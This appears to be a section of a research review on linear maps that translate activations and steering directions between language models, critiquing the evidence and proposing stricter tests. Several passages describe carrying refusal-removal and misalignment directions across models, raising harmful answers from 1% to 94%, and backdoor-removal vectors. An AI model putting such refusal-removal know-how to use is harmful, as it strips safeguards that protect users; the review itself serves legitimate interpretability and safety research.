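Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, was used to check that the target models were really complying. After a direction carried over from the source model was removed, it flagged 33% to 54% of responses as unsafe, depending on the map. It flagged 53% when the target's own direction was removed, and 6% to 8% with a random direction or no intervention.

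Other groups have had less success. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Syed (2026) used ridge maps to transfer a misalignment direction across four model families. The direction changed the targets' behavior, which would have looked like a successful transfer without controls, but random directions and directions at right angles to the real one changed it about as much.

According to the same account, Agarwal (2026) found that steering across architectures worked for most concepts in models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters and got worse below that size. Armstrong and colleagues' two smallest targets, with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, recovered 97% and 102% of the refusal effect when the fitting data included the instructions. So small size alone doesn't prevent transfer, at least for refusal. Poor coverage in the fitting data might explain Agarwal's weaker results in small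 models, but nobody has refitted the maps for those models with better data to check.

### Do directions survive a map fitted on something else?

Oozeer and colleagues used learned maps to transfer steering vectors for refusal and backdoor removal between models. In a forum post about the project, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues also required the target model to keep its ordinary ability to model language, a second condition that other studies would do well to adopt. Armstrong and colleagues say that the maps were trained on each task's own data. Success therefore shows that a map can transfer the intervention it was fitted for, but leaves open whether a map fitted for backdoors could transfer a refusal vector, or the reverse. Neither Armstrong and colleagues' description nor the abstract of Oozeer and colleagues' paper mentions such a test.

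Several studies fitted their maps on data unrelated to the direction they transferred. Bonás and colleagues recorded activations from a smaller and a larger model of the same family on harmless tool-use requests, reduced both sets to their main directions, and fitted a ridge map between them. They then used the map to transfer a direction linked to unsafe tool calls, so the map had to work on new content in the same format. They also chose the layer and strength separately for each target model, which requires some labeled tests in that model.

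*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tested a larger change of task, from Wikipedia text to truthfulness and sentiment. For each target model, the researchers fixed how much an intervention could change next-token probabilities on neutral sentences, then compared the translated direction with the target's own at that level. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the translated steering direction kept a smaller share of its effect than the translated probe kept of its accuracy. Only three of the 12 were clear enough to classify by the thresholds the researchers had set in advance. Still, the tendency is a reason not to assume that a map will steer well because it works for a probe.

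*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) shows that steering can work even when the match is poor. The researchers fitted maps between models that process images and text, without emotion labels, and used them to carry directions for six emotions from one model to another.

| Map fitted on | Direction derived from | Cosine with the target's own direction |
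|---|---|---|
| Neutral faces | Images | 0.64–0.72 |
| General photographs | Images | 0.39–0.49 |
| Images | Text | 0.18–0.29 |

(The last two rows are from four pairings that involve Ministral-3.) In all three cases, adding the carried direction made the model favor the emotion, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. This reversal helps rule out mere disruption of the model, which would not be expected to produce opposite effects when the vector's sign changes.

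A cosine of 0.2 between a translated vector and the target model's own direction is well above chance, since two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Adding the translated vector still pushes the target model along its own direction at a fifth of full strength. The vector's other components may do little if later layers ignore them, but they may also cause side effects. Comparing vectors at strengths that produce the same level of side effects is therefore more informative than comparing each at whatever strength works.

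*VERS* (2026) tested both a direction and whole activations with maps between the same models. It uses a system that describes a model's activation in words and then rebuilds the activation from that description. The researchers trained the system on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and connected it to larger Qwen3 models with linear maps. A direction that shortens the model's reasoning and reduces its expressions of doubt worked at every size they tried, up to 235 billion parameters, with the strength tuned for each model. But whole activations rebuilt on two larger models explained only 33% to 39% of the variance, compared with 63% on the small one. So a map can work for a direction while losing much of what a whole activation contains.

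### The missing test

None of these experiments fitted a map on one task and used it to replace or blend the target's activations on another. The models and data from the TruthfulQA and GSM8K study would be enough for such a test. A researcher could inject translated GSM8K activations at the same layers and strengths, once using the GSM8K map and once using the TruthfulQA map. The test should include problems that the target already solves, to count how many correct answers become wrong with each map.

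The experiment would also provide a control, which the correction rates lack. The TruthfulQA map predicts GSM8K activations worse than a constant does. If it corrected as many arithmetic errors as the GSM8K map, the corrections could not depend on an accurate translation. If it corrected far fewer, that would be the first evidence that the collapse in R² also makes the map less effective inside the target model.

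| | On the task the map was fitted on | On a different task |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the target's activations | R² is positive on unseen items | R² is usually negative between question datasets, but can stay positive for maps fitted on general text |
| Effect of whole activations or directions inside the target | Weak blends of whole activations correct some errors, with no random-vector control, and full replacement often fails. Carried directions can match the target's own | **Whole activations: untested.** Carried directions often keep part of their effect, and sometimes most of it |

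## What a general translator has to show, and how close existing maps come

Researchers may call a map general because it works on new questions from a dataset used to fit it, on other datasets, or for any direction someone later wants to translate. Each claim needs its own test, since a map that passes an easy test may fail a harder one.

Generality across models is separate from generality across tasks. *Multi-way Representation Alignment* (Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues, 2026) fits one map from each model into a shared space, so adding a model takes one new map instead of one for every existing model. It fits and tests these maps on separate parts of the same dataset, so the results don't show whether the shared space works on other tasks.

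### Five tests

| Test | What researchers keep out of the fitting | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| New items | The test items | The map predicts this target on this task |
| New formats | A template, answer type or token position | The map does not depend on that format |
| New tasks | All data from the test tasks, and close relatives of them | The map works on tasks like the ones held out |
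| Later uses | The direction or intervention, which they choose after freezing the map | The map carries features that nobody fitted it to carry |
| Effects in the target | Nothing further, but they compare the effect with random and mismatched vectors | The target can use what the map carries |

A map can pass the last two tests and still be task-specific. If its fitting data included harmful instructions, it may transfer a refusal direction well and a sentiment direction badly. The strongest evidence therefore comes from combining the tests. Researchers freeze a map, then choose a new task and a direction, and measure the direction's effect inside the target model. They have to freeze the choice of layers and the penalty as well as the weights, because choosing a layer by how well a direction works there leaks test information into the map.

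For prediction on a new task, the fitting task's mean and a map fitted on the new task remain the baselines.

The number of held-out tasks also limits the claim. Suppose a map passes on all k tasks, drawn at random from those it will meet in use. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of k passes is (1 − p)ᵏ. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance is

1 − 0.05^(1/k),

which is 28% for nine tasks and about 10% for thirty. Benchmarks are not a random sample of future tasks, so the real uncertainty is larger.

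### Carrying directions that the map was not fitted for

The *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* makes the broadest claim about language models. It proposes that one linear map relates two models' representations at suitable layers if the models share a tokenizer and training data. The claim applies only to inputs within the range the training data covers, so it doesn't extend to text unlike anything the models have seen.

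The researchers fitted maps on ten million tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and added chat data for instruction-tuned models. They found steering directions separately and used the maps to carry them from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. For refusal, the carried direction had about the same effect as the 9B model's own. The map had not been fitted for refusal, but the researchers had first searched for layers where steering worked in both models. They also averaged only 15 responses at each steering strength.

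They then used a set of multiple-choice tasks, scoring each question by how strongly the model preferred one answer over the other. The scores under the carried direction correlated highly with those under the target's own direction. But the correlation would be 1 even if neither direction had any effect, because both sets of scores would equal the unsteered ones. Correlating the changes from the unsteered scores would avoid this problem.

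The paper's other evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's activations as combinations of thousands of features, each with its own vector. A linear map from the 9B model's 16,384 feature vectors to the 2B model's left an error of about 114, much less than the same procedure left for random matrices. But the error depends on how long the vectors are. If each of the 2B model's feature vectors has length 1, a common convention, their total squared length is 16,384. The 9B vectors have 3,584 coordinates, enough to fit 3,584/16,384, or 22%, of that total even if the features were paired at random. The expected error would then be

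√(16,384 × 0.78) ≈ 113.

The reported fit would therefore be no better than chance. This isn't evidence against the hypothesis either, because the two autoencoders may list their features in different orders.

In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether a map must be fitted on text about a concept to transfer it. They fitted maps between Llama2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3.1-8B on text about one concept, then used them to transfer a steering direction for another. The table averages their results for four concepts over the six ordered pairs of models.

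| Measure | No steering | Map fitted on the same concept | Map fitted on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 1% | 94% | 51% |
| Happiness, 0–10 | 5.0 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| Fear, 0–10 | 4.6 | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| Gendered terms (fairness steering should lower this) | 78% | 51% | 42% |

The maps transferred to new concepts, but much of the effect was lost for harmfulness and happiness, and almost none remained for fear. Fairness was the exception, but its measure is also the most open to false success, because steering that disrupts the text may also reduce the number of gendered terms.

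Huang and colleagues report that steering failed to beat no steering in 17 of 216 cases when the map came from another concept, and in 4 of 216 when the map was matched. But their results tables contain only 108 comparisons of each kind. In those tables, steering did worse than no steering in 22 comparisons with a map from another concept and in 10 with a matched map.

Even an improvement over no steering doesn't show that the map carried the concept when the starting probability is low, because a random matrix can also raise it. The other seven concepts in the study use questions with two answers, and replacing the map with random matrices pushed the probabilities toward 50%. On one of these concepts, Qwen2 gave the intended answer a probability of 9% without steering, 12% to 13% with a map from another concept, and 49% to 51% with a random matrix.

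### Replacing whole activations on a new task

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) fitted a map on one kind of data and used it to replace whole activations on another, the kind of test that the TruthfulQA and GSM8K study lacked. They used small models from the Goldfish family, each trained on text in a single language.

1. They ran an English and a German model on translated sentences and averaged the activations over each sentence, giving later tokens more weight.
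2. They fitted a rotation at each layer, using about 4,000 sentence pairs.
3. Without refitting, they ran the English model on a prompt such as "The capital of France is" and recorded its activations at the country's name.
4. They ran the German model on the same prompt in German about a different country. At that country's name, they replaced its activations with the rotated English ones, from an early layer to the last.
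5. They counted a success if this raised the German model's probability for the capital of the country in the English prompt.

The test used a different task, token position and method of reading activations from the fitting data. The researchers repeated it on six more kinds of fact with the same rotations, starting every replacement at the second layer. As a ceiling, they inserted the German model's own activations from a prompt about the other fact. As a control, they inserted random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the English activations.

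| Fact | German model's own activations | Rotated English activations | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 98% | 80% | 49% |
| City to country | 96% | 75% | 43% |
| Country to continent | 88% | 53% | 5% |
| Landmark to city | 77% | 61% | 39% |
| Work to author | 55% | 47% | 17% |
| Work to composer | 75% | 79% | 64% |
| Invention to inventor | 55% | 70% | 39% |

For capitals, the success rate rose to 85% when the researchers chose the best-performing starting layer. The same choice gave 66% to 85% across five target languages, compared with ceilings of 76% to 98%.

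The paper's abstract describes these successes as flipping the prediction to the English model's answer, but the score counts any rise in the probability of the new capital. A replacement could cause such a rise by making capitals in general more likely. Zhou and colleagues saw this kind of effect with an ordinary linear map, which raised the probability of both capitals and often raised the original one more, so they left that map out of their main results. A stricter test of the rotation would require the new capital to gain more than the original. Inserting rotated activations for a third country would also be a harder control than inserting random vectors.

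The 870 tests on capitals combine only 30 facts, and the 56 tests on composers combine far fewer than 56, so the effective samples are smaller than the number of tests. The results also cover only the first piece of each answer, and the models were small and shared an architecture.

Even so, this is the best evidence that a map can carry whole activations to a new task. Using a rotation may have mattered. On held-out sentences, the linear maps had lower squared error than the rotations (0.44 versus 0.69), but the rotations found the right translation more often (89% versus 81%). The linear map's lower error did not make it more useful inside the target.

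### Reading one model through another's output layer

*Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tested a linear map between two models at the last layer, where identifiability theory gives the strongest reason to expect a linear relation. The source model processed the text, the map translated its final activation, and the target model's output matrix was used to predict the next token.

They fitted a map on 4,000 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and tested it on 100 others. Qwen2.5-7B scored 68% through Llama-3-8B's output matrix, close to the 70% it scored on its own. In the other direction, Llama scored 48%, compared with 58% on its own. The source model did nearly all the computation and the target supplied only its output matrix, so the result doesn't show that the target's layers could have continued the source's reasoning.

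Across 23 pairs of larger models, the quality of longer answers correlated strongly (0.90) with the share of tokens on which the two tokenizers agreed. Source models below 2 billion parameters produced poor text even when the tokenizers matched exactly.

Accuracy fell to zero when the researchers took activations from a quarter, half or three quarters of the way up the model. They conclude that models are linearly compatible only at the last one or two layers. But the experiment appears to have sent the translated activations straight to the output matrix, skipping the target's remaining layers. If so, the target's own middle-layer activations might have failed the same test, and trying them would show whether the map caused the failure. The results for carried directions are also evidence against the conclusion, since many of those maps worked at middle layers.

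### Embeddings of whole texts

Other promising results concern text embeddings, which are single vectors that each summarize a whole text. The models that produce them are usually trained to place similar texts close together, so two embedding models have much the same purpose. A middle-layer activation belongs to one token and contains whatever the later layers need, so success with embeddings doesn't show that middle-layer activations translate equally well.

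Gorbett and Jana fitted maps between commercial and open embedding models on Wikipedia and film reviews. They then used the maps on other tasks, with a classifier already trained on the target model's embeddings. The table shows averages over three pairs of models.

| Task | Chance | Map fitted on general text | The same, plus 128 texts from the task | Target's own embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
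| Types of question (TREC) | 17% | 61% | 84% | 96% |
| Relations between sentences (MNLI) | 33% | 56% | 62% | 68% |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | 7% | 67% | 95% | 99% |
| News topics (AG News) | 25% | 79% | 89% | 93% |

The general maps kept 55% to 80% of the target's above-chance accuracy. Gorbett and Jana take this as evidence that the relation between two output spaces is largely independent of the task. But the gains from 128 extra texts show that the general text lacked much of what these tasks needed.

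For comparison, classifiers trained from scratch on 128 labeled examples averaged 81%, 53%, 85% and 87% on the four tasks, beating the general map on three of them. Someone with 128 labels would usually do better to train a new classifier than to use a map fitted only on general text. (The paper also reports tests of "out-of-distribution detection", but those measure whether a classifier recognizes unfamiliar text, using maps fitted on the task itself. They don't test whether a map transfers.)

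Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, made a bolder claim. Their method, vec2vec, translates embeddings without ever seeing the same text embedded by both models. It therefore has no correct answers to fit, and instead trains a neural network to meet several other conditions:

- A second network should be unable to tell translated embeddings from real ones.
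- Translating an embedding to the other model's space and back should return the original.
- Distances between texts should stay about the same.

The researchers trained vec2vec on passages and user queries from Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset, using a million texts for each model with no overlap between the two sets. They tested it on new texts from the same dataset, on tweets and on patient records. They measured how often the real embedding nearest to a translated one came from the same text, with 8,192 candidates for both Natural Questions and the patient records.

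Some pairs of embedding models matched perfectly even without translation, so their scores are little evidence that the method works. Across 12 pairs that did not, average accuracy was 96% on Natural Questions and 92% on tweets, but 23% on patient records. The lowest score on patient records was 1%, for translation from GTR to E5.

This failure did not show up in cosine similarity, which for translation from GTR to E5 was 0.83 on Natural Questions and 0.82 on patient records. A baseline that matched almost no texts correctly on Natural Questions also had a cosine of 0.83 for this pair.

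Similar candidates may explain part of the drop, as with the symbolic texts in the five-model study. Training vec2vec on other patient records would show how much of the drop they explain. Jha and colleagues also note that training is unstable, and they kept the best of several runs. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), replaces the neural network with linear transformations.

### Connecting models through their caches

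As a transformer reads a text, each attention layer stores two vectors per token, a key and a value, in the KV cache so that later tokens can refer back to them. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to combine the source's cache with the target's. The target keeps its own cache, the network adds a correction to it, and a learned gate at each layer turns the correction on or off.

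They trained the connector on 500,000 examples of general instructions and answers, then tested it on four benchmarks outside the training data, covering science, general knowledge and questions in Chinese. Average accuracy was 6.4% to 14.2% higher than for the individual models, and about 3.1% to 5.4% higher than when the source passed text to the target.

These results are weaker evidence of translation, because the connector learned by task-loss matching and could have improved the target's own cache or passed on a hint about the answer instead of translating. Training a connector in the same way, but with a second copy of the target as its source, would show how much of the gain needs a different model. In some of the paper's further analyses, the connector was trained on MMLU, which is closely related to one of the four benchmarks, so those results test something closer to the fitted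 task.

*Think Before You Speak* (2026) blends the caches of two Qwen3 models without a trained connector, and the blend can outperform both models. The method requires caches of the same dimensions, and the tested pairs also share a tokenizer. Separately trained models should have no common coordinates, so this success suggests that models in one family can be unusually easy to connect. Results within a family may therefore be weak evidence about models from different companies.

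### A parallel from brain imaging

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they compare people's brain activity. *Hyperalignment* treats a pattern of activity as a vector, with one coordinate for each measured location. The same location can respond differently in two people, so researchers have to learn how one person's coordinates correspond to the other's.

They often do this by showing everyone the same film. *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space* describes how the method rotates each person's responses to match a shared reference at each moment. It fitted the rotations on three parts of a nature documentary and tested them on new items from the fourth. *Behaviorally-relevant features of observed actions dominate cortical representational geometry in natural vision* went further, fitting the alignment on about an hour of *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and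 applying it to data from a separate experiment.

A film has an advantage as data for fitting an alignment because it varies in many ways at once. To measure that advantage, researchers would need to fit one alignment on a film and another on a narrow set of pictures, then test each on the other's data. The same comparison would be useful for language models, with general text in place of the film and one benchmark in place of the pictures.

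### Broad text, task prompts or separate maps

Someone who doesn't yet know how they will use a map can only fit it on broad text. Ordinary prose seems better for this than a collection of benchmarks, since maps fitted on eight question datasets still averaged an R² of −0.62 on a ninth. But the results with embeddings and with concepts carried between models show that the loss can be large even when the map is fitted on general text, so the map needs testing for each new use.

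If the intended task is known, the best option is usually to add a few unlabeled prompts from it that match its format and token position. In the refusal experiments, 32 such prompts were enough, and refitting the shared space for five models fixed most of its failure on code and non-English text.

If the broad data never vary along a direction, a few prompts that do can be enough to learn the alignment along it, no matter how many other texts are included, as long as λ is not too large.

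This does not work if the tasks conflict. Suppose N broad texts and m task prompts vary along the same direction by the same average amount, but the broad texts imply a slope of a where the task needs b. Without a penalty, the fitted slope is

(Na + mb)/(N + m).

With 10,000 broad texts and 100 task prompts, the slope moves only 1% of the way from a to b, so the researcher has to give the task prompts more weight or fit a separate map.

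Using a separate map for each task requires knowing which task each input belongs to. In monitoring, inputs arrive without task labels, and an input from an unfamiliar task still gets a prediction from one of the maps. The shared map for nine tasks lost only 0.01 in R² on average, so separate maps make sense mainly when a direct comparison shows a clear benefit.

### How the candidates compare

The English–German rotation comes closest to a general translator because the same frozen map passed the tests of a new task, a new token position and an effect inside the target model. No candidate has passed all five tests on a wide range of tasks with strict controls.

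| Candidate | Fitting data | What changed in the test | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* | Ten million tokens of general text, plus chat for some models | Steering directions found separately | Refusal steering about as strong as the target's own | Layers chosen by steering success, and one model family |
| Huang and colleagues | Text about one concept | The concept carried | Harmful answers rose from 1% to 51%, compared with 94% for a matched map | Large losses on some concepts |
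| Zhou and colleagues | About 4,000 translated sentence pairs | Task, token position and use | 80% success on capitals, compared with 49% for random vectors and a ceiling of 98% | Lenient score, small models and short answers |
| Gorbett and Jana, embeddings | Wikipedia and film reviews | Four classification tasks | 55% to 80% of above-chance accuracy kept | Whole-text embeddings only |
| Gorbett and Jana, text generation | 4,000 questions from MMLU | New questions from MMLU | 68%, compared with the source's own 70% | No new task, and only the target's output matrix used |
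| Jha and colleagues | A million unpaired texts per model | Tweets and patient records | 92% and 23% correct matches across 12 pairs | Whole-text embeddings only, and no map fitted on patient records for comparison |
| Fu and colleagues | 500,000 instructions with answers | Four benchmarks | Accuracy 6.4% to 14.2% above the individual models | Fitted by task loss, so the gain may not come from translation |
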